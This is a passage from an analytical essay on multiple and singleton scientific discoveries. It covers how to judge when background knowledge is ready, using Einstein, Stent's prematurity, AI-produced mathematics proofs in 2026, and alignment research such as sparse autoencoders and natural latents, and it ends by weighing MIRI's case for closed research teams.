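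A longer period without a rival discovery is stronger evidence of a dominant team. After twenty years, no rival would have appeared in 5 per cent of the equal cases and 22 per cent of the unequal ones, which would raise the probability of a dominant team from 50 to 81 per cent. But the test requires that rivals not know of the discovery for those twenty years, and most discoverers publish long before that, though Cavendish and Galois are exceptions. Nobody can run the test on Shannon's theorem, because anyone capable of finding it has been able to read it since 1948.

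### What the model leaves out

In the model, the teams have no effect on one another. Real rivals supply each other with tools, criticism and sometimes the problem itself, so the loss of one may slow the rest. If losing the strong team also halved the rates of the three weak ones, the wait without it would be 33 years instead of 16.7. But if the lost team's money and students went to the others, their rates would rise and the loss would matter less.

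Many large discoveries also require several steps in a fixed order. Suppose there are three steps, each as hard as the single problem above, and everyone hears of each step as soon as someone takes it. The discovery then takes 15 years on average, whether the teams are equal or one is stronger. Removing one of the equal teams raises the average to 20 years, and removing the strong team raises it to 50. The delays add up, so someone who is ahead at every step makes far more difference than someone who is ahead only once.

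The model's most important limitation is probably that it starts with four teams already working on the problem. Suppose instead that a researcher takes up a question that nobody else is working on and that others would answer in 30 years. Even with a success rate of 1 per cent a year, the researcher brings the answer forward by about 4 years on average. That is more than twice the contribution of one of the four equal teams, each with a success rate of 5 per cent a year.

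This calculation supports Wentworth's advice more than any list of singletons does. But the researcher finds nothing in about three cases out of four. The comparison also assumes that the neglected question is as valuable as the popular one, and people often neglect questions because they are not worth answering.

### Einstein and special relativity

Albert Einstein published the special theory of relativity in 1905 and completed the general theory in 1915. *Einstein's impact on the physics of the twentieth century* reports the common view that the special theory was "in the air" around 1905, while the general theory was hardly conceivable without him. If that is right, Einstein made little difference to whether special relativity was discovered, but a very large difference to whether general relativity was.

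Special relativity describes how measurements differ between observers who move at a constant speed relative to each other. The formulas for converting one observer's times and distances into the other's are known as the Lorentz transformation. The one for time is

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

where t and x are the time and place of an event for one observer, t′ is its time for the other, v is their relative speed and c is the speed of light. Suppose that two flashes occur at the same moment for the first observer, as far apart as light travels in a second. For an observer moving along the line between them at 60 per cent of the speed of light, the flashes occur 0.75 seconds apart.

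Others had the formulas of the Lorentz transformation before Einstein. MathPages' *Who Invented Relativity?* traces formulas of the same form to Woldemar Voigt in 1887, and the transformation as used in electromagnetism to George FitzGerald, Joseph Larmor and the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz by the 1890s. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré published a corrected version of Lorentz's latest formulas on 5 June 1905, and Einstein submitted his paper on special relativity on 30 June. Weinstein (2025), in *Convergences and Divergences*, finds no evidence that Einstein had seen Poincaré's note. By mid-May, Einstein was discussing his paper's central ideas with friends in Bern, including a method for synchronising clocks with light signals.

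In February 1955, two months before he died, Einstein wrote to his biographer Carl Seelig that the special theory of relativity was, in retrospect, "ripe for discovery in 1905", because Lorentz had found the transformation and Poincaré had gone deeper into it. He said he had known Lorentz's work of 1895, but not Lorentz's later work or Poincaré's related work. His new step was to realise that the transformation concerned space and time in general, not only electricity and magnetism. He underlined the word "special" in the handwritten letter, which suggests that he did not want the remark to cover the general theory, though he did not say that the general theory had been unripe.

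Giacomini (2025), in *Lorentz, Poincaré, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity*, argues that the real revolution was James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism, and that special relativity necessarily followed from it. The physicist Naresh Dadhich (2016), in *Understanding General Relativity after 100 years*, thinks that someone else would have found special relativity within a year or two if Einstein had not. Many people were working on the problem. Weinstein cites the historian Gerald Holton's count of eight papers on the electrodynamics of moving bodies in a single German journal between 1902 and 1905.

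This is strong evidence that the formulas were ready to be discovered, and Einstein did little or nothing to hasten them. It doesn't show the same for the framework. Lorentz and Einstein would both have calculated 0.75 seconds for the two flashes, but Lorentz believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, and that only an observer at rest in the ether measures the true time. He regarded the other observer's time as a mathematical convenience. Poincaré also kept the ether and the idea of a true time. Einstein dropped the ether and treated the two observers' times as equally real.

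Lorentz later blamed his failure to find special relativity on "clinging to the idea" of a single true time. According to MathPages, neither he nor Poincaré ever fully embraced Einstein's view, even after Einstein published it, so neither seems likely to have reached it soon on his own. Max Born, who already knew the formulas when he read Einstein's paper in 1907, called its reasoning a revelation. Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson thinks it would have taken at least ten years for someone else to have the idea. Someone else could plausibly have produced a theory with the right equations within a year or two, but Einstein's understanding of them would probably have taken longer. In that respect Wentworth was right to put special relativity on his list, though he was wrong to think that Lorentz and Poincaré had had the mathematics for twenty years.

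### Einstein and general relativity

General relativity explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Einstein began developing it in 1907, when he realised that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight, and concluded that gravity and acceleration have the same effects within a small region. According to *Einstein and Hilbert*, he had all the physical consequences of the future theory by Christmas of that year, but needed another eight years to find the mathematics.

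The mathematics of curved spaces already existed, but Einstein did not know it. Weinstein (2023), in *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?*, describes how Einstein asked his old classmate Marcel Grossmann for help in the summer of 1912. Grossmann told him the next day that he needed Bernhard Riemann's geometry. That winter Einstein wrote down equations close to the final ones, but in the spring of 1913 he abandoned them for a worse set. When he and his friend Michele Besso used the new set to calculate how far Mercury's orbit shifts each century, they got 18 seconds of arc, while astronomers had observed about 45. Einstein returned to his earlier approach in 1915 and got the right answer. Weinstein concludes that Grossmann and Besso contributed a great deal, but that the framework remained mainly Einstein's.

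In November 1915 Einstein and the mathematician David Hilbert presented their equations for gravity within days of each other. Hilbert had heard Einstein lecture on an earlier version of the theory for a week at Göttingen that summer, according to MacTutor's *General relativity*. Because Hilbert had learned the problem from Einstein, the gap of a few days doesn't show how much longer the theory would have taken without Einstein. MacTutor also traces the competing theories of Gunnar Nordström, Max Abraham and Gustav Mie to Einstein's early attempts.

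Einstein may even have been slow at the last step. The philosopher of physics John Norton (2000) writes in *Nature is the Realisation of the Simplest Conceivable Mathematical Ideas* that Einstein came to believe he had delayed general relativity by three years, and nearly lost priority for the equations, because he had neglected mathematical simplicity. A better mathematician who started from Einstein's ideas of 1912 might have finished sooner. His largest contribution was probably posing the problem in 1907, when nobody else was trying to extend relativity to accelerated motion and gravity together. Even in 1913, Max Planck and Walther Nernst, who came to Zurich to recruit him for Berlin, were mainly interested in what he could do for quantum physics. BioEd Online's *Einstein was no lone genius* notes that gravity was not a pressing problem for either of them.

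Estimates of how long general relativity would have taken without Einstein vary widely. Dadhich thinks nobody would have asked for a new theory of gravity until astronomers discovered quasars in the 1960s. A 2015 article in The Conversation raises the possibility that physicists would still be at a loss to explain gravity today. Both seem too pessimistic. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, which special relativity rules out, so anyone who accepted special relativity had a reason to look for a replacement. Poincaré had sketched one in 1905. Astronomers had also known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's law.

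Nordström's work is the best evidence of where that search would have led. He tried to fit gravity into special relativity with as few changes as possible, keeping space and time flat. In *Einstein, Nordström and the early demise of scalar, Lorentz-covariant theories of gravitation* (1992), Norton shows that even this conservative approach led to a connection between gravity and curved spacetime. The resulting theory wrongly predicted that the Sun's gravity would not bend starlight, but it contained the central idea. Norton doubts that this shows much about timing, however, because Einstein was all along urging Nordström to work out his theory's consequences.

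General relativity is a clear example of the dependence between discoverers that the model leaves out, because Einstein influenced his rivals. Without Einstein in 1907, Nordström would have lacked his most persistent critic and Hilbert might never have taken up the problem. Counting Einstein's rivals in 1915 therefore underestimates how long the theory would have been delayed without him.

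## Judging whether background knowledge is ready

When Einstein began work on general relativity in 1907, Riemann's geometry and the puzzle of Mercury's orbit were both about half a century old. Even so, he had no competitors, because nobody else had connected them as parts of one problem.

Background knowledge is therefore ready when the necessary concepts and tools exist, someone has stated the problem so that others can work on it, and enough people care about the answer. In the waiting-time model, a field's rate of success is the number of people working on a problem multiplied by each person's chance of solving it in a year. If the available tools give each person a 2 per cent chance, ten people will take 5 years on average and one person will take 50. If nobody has stated the problem, the tools can go unused indefinitely.

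### The four cases compared

The last prerequisite in this table is the most recent idea or tool the discoverers relied on. Information and causal graphs have two rows each because the formula and the later theory had different histories.

| Discovery | Last prerequisite | Years until discovery | Had anyone posed the problem? | Independent discoverers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computability, 1936 | Gödel's coding of proofs as numbers, 1931 | 5 | Yes, Hilbert | Two, plus Post for unsolvability |
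| Formula for channel capacity, 1948 | Pulse-code modulation, 1938 | 10 | Yes, communications engineers | At least three |
| Theorem on rare errors, 1948 | Hartley's measure of information, 1928 | 20 | No | One |
| Algorithmic complexity, 1960 | Shannon's theory, 1948 | 12 | Only vaguely | Three |
| Formula for interventions, 1986 | Rubin's potential outcomes, 1974 | 12 | Yes, but differently in each discipline | Two or three |
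| Do-calculus, 1995 | Interventions on graphs, 1993 | 2 | Only within two groups | One |

The number of discoverers depends more on whether anyone had posed the problem than on how long the tools had been available. The two discoveries with a single known discoverer answered questions that hardly anyone had asked, while Hilbert's problem and the engineers' problem attracted several people. Algorithmic complexity is the exception, with three discoverers and no agreed problem. Six rows can't establish a rule, and hindsight affects the fourth column too, because once several people have found the same thing, it is easy to believe that the problem was already widely recognized.

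The dates of the prerequisites are even less certain, because they depend on which discoverer's route one follows. Post had most of the argument for unsolvability by 1921, ten years before Gödel's paper, so Gödel's coding cannot have been strictly necessary. If Turing's universal machine was the last prerequisite for algorithmic complexity, the wait was 24 years instead of 12. Anyone making such a table in 1930 would have had to guess which missing idea would matter.

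### Premature discoveries

In "Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery" (1972), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent called a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge. Prematurity in this sense can explain why contemporaries ignored a discovery, because it isn't defined by their ignoring it. Stent's test concerns the state of knowledge at the time, so in principle one can apply it before knowing whether the discovery will be accepted. He applied it to two claims of his own day, telepathy and the transfer of memories between animals by injection. He thought scientists could reasonably set both aside even if the experiments were sound, because they had no way to build on the results.

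Stent's main example was the 1944 finding by Oswald Avery and two colleagues that DNA can pass a hereditary trait from one strain of bacteria to another. Many geneticists knew about the paper but did little with it. Chemists at the time believed that DNA was a chain that repeated the same four units in the same order, and such a chain could hardly carry hereditary information. By about 1950 the chemist Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the four units differ between species, which removed that objection.

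This account fits the circle of virus researchers to which Stent belonged better than it fits everyone else. Avery's paper prompted Joshua Lederberg, then a medical student, to look for the exchange of genes between bacteria, which he found in 1946. Avery's result was hard to connect with accepted chemistry, but it also led Chargaff to study DNA, and his work changed that chemistry. A discovery can therefore fail Stent's test and still help create the knowledge it lacks, if a few people take it seriously.

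Ernest Hook's collection *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery* (2002) applies Stent's idea to many other cases and raises further difficulties. In it, Nathaniel Comfort examines Barbara McClintock, whose work on movable genetic elements in maize is a popular example of a discovery ahead of its time. Comfort argued that geneticists accepted early on that the elements move, so that result was not premature. They resisted her theory that these elements control how an organism develops, but later work did not vindicate the theory, and it was probably wrong.

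Hook wrote about the chemist Ida Noddack, who suggested in 1934 that Enrico Fermi's neutrons might have broken uranium nuclei into large pieces. Physicists ignored the idea until the discovery of nuclear fission at the end of 1938. Noddack's suggestion made sense to a chemist, but it clashed with what physicists believed about how nuclei lose particles. Stent's test treats generally accepted knowledge as a single body, which can be misleading. In the case of the causal formula, epidemiologists, economists and philosophers each had different parts of the knowledge they needed.

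Discoveries can also come late. In "Postmature Scientific Discovery?" (1986), Lederberg and the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman called a discovery postmature if scientists could have made it earlier with the methods they had and would have understood its importance. Their example was Lederberg's discovery of gene exchange in bacteria, which bacteriologists had missed partly because they assumed that bacteria reproduce only by dividing. Hamming's error-correcting code, which telegraph operators could have used decades earlier, is probably another example.

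Stent's test can help explain why a finished paper gets no response, but it can't be used to predict whether a field is about to find a new concept, because until someone has the concept, there are no implications to connect to accepted knowledge.

### Signs that one could see in advance

Separate groups sometimes arrive at parts of the same answer. In 1948 an editor who had received the papers of Laplume, Tuller and Earp could have seen that any good radio engineer was able to find a formula relating bandwidth, power and noise. But those papers would have given no hint of Shannon's theorem on rare errors. Partial results show that background knowledge is ready for the part they share, and people usually learn what the full answer is only when someone completes it. Groups may also agree because they heard the same talk, as several of the engineers did.

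An agreed problem statement is easier to check for, since one can ask several people in a field to write down the problem and compare their answers. Logicians in 1930 would easily have agreed on a statement of the Entscheidungsproblem. But a well-stated problem can stay open for a very long time, and the discoverers of algorithmic complexity worked without one. The statement can also suggest the wrong kind of answer. Hilbert asked for a general method, but logicians instead defined "method" and proved that no such method exists.

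When several people fail at the same obstacle, their failures may show exactly what is missing. Post and Gödel independently hesitated because they lacked the analysis of computation that Turing supplied in 1936. Their shared difficulty seems a good sign that the problem was worth working on, but it was hard for others to see, because Post's reasons were in his notebooks and Gödel's in a private conversation. Most failures leave even less trace. Even a known shared obstacle may not be close to being overcome. People may all have stopped there because they share a habit of thought, or because it cannot be overcome at all.

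### What AI has done with posed problems

AI has made it possible to test readiness more directly for problems that someone has already stated. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, Retraction Watch reported that month. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

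The model made some progress on about 9 per cent of the problems. It had no new experiments to draw on, so existing knowledge was enough for the steps it took. On those problems, mathematicians had lacked time, luck or familiarity with some distant part of the literature, and had not been waiting for a discovery elsewhere. The other 91 per cent are much less informative, because a failed prompt doesn't show whether a problem needs a new concept or just a longer search or a more capable model.

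A harder problem was solved the following month. For a table of numbers with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables the two also differ only in the signs of their terms, yet there are quick methods for calculating the determinant, and no one could find one for the permanent. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists. VP is roughly the class of formulas that one can calculate with a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The permanent is among the hardest formulas in VNP, a class that contains VP. If the permanent is not in VP, the two classes differ.

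Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic had released a proof that VP ≠ VNP and that OpenAI had released another a few hours later. The proof checker Lean verified both. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of a table with n rows and columns takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c. Ignoring the constant, this is n^((log n)^(1/3)), and because the exponent grows with n, the number of operations eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. OpenAI's bound is weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

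### Were the two proofs independent?

Quanta does not say whether the two proofs were independent. *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, an item by miho on the Czech technology site Root.cz, calls them independent but offers no evidence. The most detailed account, 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese technology press, puts them 3 hours and 47 minutes apart. Anthropic's paper has 70 pages and 73,000 lines of Lean code, and OpenAI's has 30 pages and 440,000 lines. OpenAI dated its result to 6 November, more than two weeks before the release, but showed nothing to support the date.

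OpenAI probably did not take Anthropic's finished proof. Less than four hours is very little time, even for a model, to absorb one proof, write a different one and produce 440,000 lines of checked code. OpenAI's bound is also weaker, and a copyist would have had little reason to settle for that. OpenAI's paper also goes beyond Anthropic's proof by covering circuits that only approximate the permanent ever more closely, although its Lean code does not check that part.

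The methods overlap, however. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that his first impression, the next day, was that the techniques look similar, with a difficult compression step followed by diagonalization, the method Kleene and Turing used in the 1930s. 新智元 describes two different routes. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, which would reconcile the two descriptions. Anthropic's paper also cites more than a hundred earlier works, including a manuscript by OpenAI. Most likely, neither company had the other's proof, but both started from the same literature, and Anthropic's model also had some of OpenAI's work.

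The gap of less than four hours is weak evidence of when the companies found their proofs, because a company that already has a proof has every reason to release it as soon as a rival publishes. Merton's scientists did the same. Neither company has disclosed how long its model worked on the problem. Even if OpenAI's date is right, Anthropic's model may have found its proof earlier, so nobody outside the companies can tell which proof came first.

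The discoverers were less independent in a July 2026 case that Hall described in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*, for Scientific American. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, and two professors in California submitted separate papers three hours apart on unclonable encryption, which uses quantum physics to stop anyone splitting an encrypted message into two readable copies. Ragavan and Amit Sahai, one of the professors, had heard the question in the same talk earlier that month. The two groups used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, in different ways, but both credited it with their main ideas, so they were not fully separate discoverers.

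The encryption case is still good evidence about readiness. Ragavan had tried the problem a couple of years earlier and failed, and when he heard it again, he was surprised that it was still open. The model was the main thing that had changed. One could say that the knowledge had been ready for years, or that the model itself was the last prerequisite and arrived in 2026. If the second description is right, AI's successes are better evidence of how much search tools have improved than of how close human mathematicians were.

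### How well experts judged the obstacles

For more than forty years, nobody had proved a bound for the permanent of an m by m table much better than m² log m. Some researchers concluded that they needed deep mathematics from other fields. In 2001 Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni began a programme to attack the problem with algebraic geometry and the theory of symmetry. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry. The proof adapts a tool devised by Volker Strassen to split the problem into two cases, then settles one with an argument about the rank of a matrix and the other by diagonalization. Experts had correctly identified the obstacle but misjudged what was needed to overcome it.

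Tom Gur, a computer scientist at Cambridge, sees more novelty in the advance. According to 张, he told New Scientist that it goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before. Gur and Fortnow can both be right, because the ingredients were old but nobody had known how to combine them. Working that out may be most of the discovery. Saying that existing knowledge sufficed is therefore a weak claim in mathematics, where every theorem follows from what people already accept. It rules out the need for a new experiment but leaves open how much invention the proof required.

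Shared failure misled the field more seriously over the exponential time hypothesis, which states that any method for solving a standard version of the satisfiability problem takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Decades of attempts had produced faster methods, but all were still exponential, and many theorists treated the hypothesis as a safe assumption. *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it in October 2026.

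Specialists also disagree about what comes next. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. After the two proofs, Fortnow wrote that an answer is still "far out of reach for man or machine", because algebraic methods cannot handle the full power of ordinary computation. On the same day, Aaronson wondered whether a proof would come tomorrow, next month or in a year, and said nobody knows. The problem can be stated in one line, and attempts to solve it have been documented for fifty years. If two people who know the field as well as anyone and had read the same papers can't agree on whether it is ready to be solved, judgments about vaguer problems deserve little confidence.

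### Concepts that nobody has posed as problems

The models of 2026 worked on problems with an exact statement. Lean could check whether a proof established that statement, but it cannot check whether the statement is the right one. 新智元 notes that a person still has to compare the theorem in the code with the one in the paper and make sure that no definition has changed.

In each of the four historical cases, a definition was missing. A proof checker in 1930 could have verified a proposed decision method, but not a proof that no method exists, because nobody had defined "method". A model that supplied a definition would have faced the objection Gödel made to Church. Shannon's question about rare errors was even harder to reach, because in 1940 somebody first had to think it worth asking.

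A better experiment would be to train a model only on texts written before 1936 and see whether it defines computability. The prompt would have to avoid giving away the answer, because asking "what can a clerk calculate by rule?" already does part of Turing's work. Until someone runs such experiments successfully, a model's record on several thousand stated problems is good evidence that many stated problems were ready to be solved, but weak evidence about concepts that nobody has asked for. Few people have tested whether models can find such concepts, so it would be rash to conclude that they can't.

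### MIRI's claim about 2018

Alignment researchers have to judge readiness without hindsight. In a 2018 post written with colleagues, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, claimed that some kinds of research become far easier at particular places and times. For becoming less confused about alignment, he thought, MIRI in 2018 was such a place and time. He gave four reasons:

- MIRI had already succeeded at this kind of research, and its staff had inherited the traditions that grew up around it.
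- Its researchers shared a taste for getting the foundations of a subject right.
- Their intuitions were becoming easier to pass on and to apply to new problems.
- Machine learning was advancing quickly, and contact with a lively practical field tends to spark ideas.

Only the last of these reasons, the argument from machine learning, is about whether the time was right. The others are about MIRI and could all be true in a year when the field was not ready at all. They support the view that an unusual team could make the discovery, which is closer to the lone-genius account than to Merton's. The argument from machine learning also applied to every other research group, and it has become stronger each year since.

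Soares's post also contains good evidence against the claim. He wrote that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle" and that MIRI was still confused about how to name the alignment problem, so outsiders had no clear statement of it to work on. He added that most people in the field looked oddly at MIRI's researchers when they expressed excitement about their results, so few people outside MIRI cared about the questions as MIRI understood them. The concepts and tools may have been available, but by his own account the other two parts of readiness were largely missing.

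Soares's strongest evidence is logical induction, a 2016 MIRI result on how a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. He wrote that a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of this kind, and now MIRI could. This shows that one confusion was ready to be resolved. But Soares also expected that some confusions could not be resolved until others had been, so success at one step is weak evidence about the next.

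His historical examples support the same conclusion. He cited Archimedes, who used methods close to calculus, to show that a researcher can have largely correct intuitions long before anyone makes them precise. Archimedes died some 1,900 years before Newton and Leibniz, so a team like him would be right about the mathematics but badly misjudge when it could be made precise. MIRI gave up on its new research directions within about two years, which counts somewhat against the claim, although the failure of one team's approach doesn't show that the time was wrong for every approach.

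### Multiples within alignment

If the concepts alignment needs were ready to be discovered, we would expect separate groups to find some of them at about the same time. Soares lists timeless decision theory among MIRI's conceptual advances and calls updateless decision theory its successor. These theories deal with choices that other people can predict. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. On tails, they ask you for $100. On heads, they give you $10,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying looks like a pure loss. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950. Under updateless decision theory, you would pay even after seeing tails, because that was the best policy before the toss.

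The two theories are similar but not independent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had discussed timeless decision theory on the forum LessWrong without publishing it in full. Wei Dai opened his 2009 post on the updateless theory, "Towards a New Decision Theory", by saying that publication seemed unlikely to come soon, so he was combining ideas from the forum with some of his own. The philosopher Christopher Meacham's "Binding and Its Consequences" (2010), which also evaluates choices by the policy one would have adopted at the start, is a better candidate for an independent discovery. Meacham came to it from academic work on whether people should commit themselves in advance. Philosophers had argued about problems of this type since the 1960s, so this multiple, if it is one, grew out of puzzles others had already posed.

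Sparse autoencoders came closer to a dead heat. A language model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers, and a single number in the list often responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites this list x as a much longer list f, most of whose entries are zero, and then reconstructs x from f. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f1| + |f2| + …)

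where x̂ is the reconstruction and λ sets the penalty for using many entries at once. Ideally, each entry of f then stands for one recognisable thing, such as text in Arabic. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published results with this method in September 2023, and Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic followed in October.

The close timing fits Merton's account well, but both groups were answering the same challenge. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* had described the problem in September 2022 and named this family of methods as one way to attack it. In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, who later worked with Cunningham, posted early results with two colleagues. The near-tie shows that the problem, once stated with a suggested method, was ready for several teams to work on, much as pulse-code modulation had made the capacity formula ready to be discovered. It doesn't show that the method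 reveals the concepts a model actually uses.

### Rediscovering older methods

The idea was also older than either paper. In 2018 Anant Subramanian and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to make word representations interpretable, and in 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied a related technique to the same type of language model that Anthropic studied. Cases like this have contributed to a wider complaint. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that researchers in natural language processing, the older field that studies how computers handle text, are frustrated with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a neural network works by examining its internal parts. They say the newcomers don't engage with mainstream academic venues and so tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods.

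Under Merton's definition, such rediscoveries are multiples, however many years apart they come. But they are poor evidence that a field can now reach a concept that nobody has. When a second team reinvents a published method, this shows that the team had not read the literature, and perhaps that the method was never very hard to find. A count of multiples used to judge how ready alignment is should exclude these cases, because otherwise the parts of the field where researchers read the least literature will look the most ready.

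### Natural latents and condensation

The most interesting candidate is a pair of theories about what makes a good concept. John Wentworth, the researcher who recommends studying singletons, developed natural latents with David Lorell and published the mathematics in 2023. Sam Eisenstat, who had worked at MIRI, presented his theory of condensation in 2025. Both theories are meant to explain when two minds that observe the same world will form the same concepts, since people can hardly tell an AI system what they value if its concepts don't match theirs.

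A small example shows how natural latents relate to Eisenstat's approach. Let a, b and c be independent coin tosses, and let observation X consist of a and c, and Y of b and c. X and Y must be independent once the natural latent is known, and it must be possible to work out the latent from either one alone. The toss c meets both conditions. Eisenstat asks how to store the information so that answering a question requires looking up no more than necessary. The best arrangement puts a in a box for questions about X, b in a box for questions about Y, and c in a box that serves both. Answering a question about X then takes two bits and reconstructing everything takes three, the minimum set by Shannon entropy. The shared box contains c, which is the natural latent.

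The theories therefore agree on a result in the simplest case, but their frameworks differ. Wentworth and Lorell look for a single variable that accounts for everything the observations have in common. Eisenstat allows many boxes, one for each group of observations that share something, and judges the whole arrangement by its cost. Both theories include proofs that, under suitable conditions, two people who do the task well will arrive at matching variables.

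Independence is harder to establish. Eisenstat started from storage requirements, which suggests that he did not simply extend Wentworth's definitions. But the two belonged to the same small community, and Wentworth had been writing publicly about natural abstractions for several years before Eisenstat's theory appeared. Both also used Shannon's measure of information. Their relationship looks more like those within Church's circle, where people with different definitions talked to one another, than like the one between Church and Turing.

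Even if the two theories turn out to be independent, they would show that background knowledge is ready for only one question, which Wentworth had done much to pose. That would still be more evidence of readiness than MIRI could cite in 2018. It would be a stronger sign if someone outside the community, such as a statistician or neuroscientist, arrived at the same variables while trying to solve a different problem.

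## The case for small, closed teams in alignment research

In his 2018 post claiming that the time was right for deconfusion, Nate Soares also announced that MIRI would stop publishing most of its research. Under this "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, a result stayed inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. The post is still the fullest public defence of closed research on the foundations of alignment.

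### MIRI's reasons

Soares's case has four main premises:

- Clarifications tend to come from small communities. His example is Michael Faraday, who explored electricity and magnetism by intuition and experiment, and James Clerk Maxwell, who turned Faraday's intuitions into equations.
- Seclusion frees thought. At closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room, MIRI's researchers reported that they could think more freely. When they expected to publish, they had flinched from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked.
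- The field loses little. Machine learning researchers had no use for logical induction, and people who read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had written them.
- Some insights could speed up dangerous AI.

Soares explained the danger with two comparisons. In interval arithmetic, a computer replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, so that rounding errors cannot grow unnoticed. This makes calculations safer but no faster, so whoever discovers the technique might as well publish it. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph, but researchers relied on it to develop the methods that can. Soares did not know which of the two a theory of alignment would resemble. He thought it might take years to find out, so he favoured long delays before publication.

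Soares also listed the policy's drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get criticism from outsiders and persuade donors. Other groups would lack its insights, and keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships. The longer MIRI held a result back, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely someone was to find it independently and duplicate the work. Soares expected these drawbacks to be substantial but thought the policy would still speed up MIRI's research overall.

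The third and fourth premises are in tension, since a result that is useless to outsiders would not normally be dangerous in their hands. Soares could answer that an idea may be useless today and dangerous after ten years of further work. But if capability researchers, who try to make AI more powerful, could develop the idea in that time, outside alignment researchers probably could too.

### Faraday, Maxwell and the closed room

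Faraday and Maxwell are a poor example of a closed team. Faraday was forty years older, and Maxwell learned Faraday's ideas largely by reading *Experimental Researches in Electricity*, a series of papers published from the 1830s onwards. Oliver Heaviside, a former telegraph operator with no university education, later condensed Maxwell's theory into the few equations that physicists now use. Soares wrote that Faraday didn't need to promote his journal because he could wait for someone to distil it, but Maxwell could distil Faraday's ideas only because Faraday had already published them.

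In 1832 Faraday left a sealed note at the Royal Society suggesting that magnetic effects take time to spread, like ripples on water. Nobody opened it until 1937. When Maxwell proposed that light is an electromagnetic wave, he credited a similar speculation that Faraday had published in 1846.

Soares's claim about small communities is better supported. Turing, Post, Laplume and Solomonoff worked mostly alone, Church had a handful of students, and the Pittsburgh group had three main members. But most of these people took their problems from published work, and nearly all published their answers promptly. Post withheld his 1921 results, and they influenced none of the others.

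Working in seclusion can also help. Turing wrote his paper without supervision, and it might have been more conventional if he had spent that year in Princeton explaining his ideas to Church. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's last theorem almost in secret for seven years before announcing a proof in 1993. Privacy probably helped him concentrate, but it took a referee to find a gap in the proof, which Wiles repaired the following year with his former student Richard Taylor.

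MIRI's evidence about seclusion is weaker, because it consists of researchers' reports of how they felt. People who think more freely may also have more bad ideas. Even if seclusion does help, it justifies only delaying publication. Researchers can work in private and decide afterwards whether to publish, without making secrecy the default.

### What the team-size study supports

The best-known study of team size, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019), analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. It found that small teams more often introduce new ideas, while large teams more often develop existing ones. *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019), which summarises the study for astronomers, defines a small team as three people or fewer. Wu, Wang and Evans also found that individuals and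 small teams tended to build on older and less popular work, while large teams followed recent, prominent ideas, many of which small teams had introduced.

The study measured novelty with the disruption index, whose faults may explain the result. Huang and Xie conclude that, for scientific papers, the small teams' advantage is "largely an artifact of measurement". They add that large teams produced many of the recognised breakthroughs of recent decades. Lin, Yang and Wu dispute this, so the evidence for small teams is unsettled.

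Even if the original finding is right, it does not support secrecy. Every team in the data had published a paper, obtained a patent or released software. Small teams could draw on old and unpopular ideas only because someone had recorded them. In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, Evans recommends funding "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts" and accepting that most will fail. This is a good argument for funding many groups like MIRI, and perhaps for letting them work apart so they don't all converge on one approach. But if each group keeps its failures private, the others are likely to repeat them.

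### A secret discovery at GCHQ

Historians can seldom tell what was lost through secrecy, because secret work leaves no public record. Public-key cryptography is an exception. Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and distributing keys was difficult for the armed forces. Ellis's *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* describes how GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, found a way to do without a shared key.

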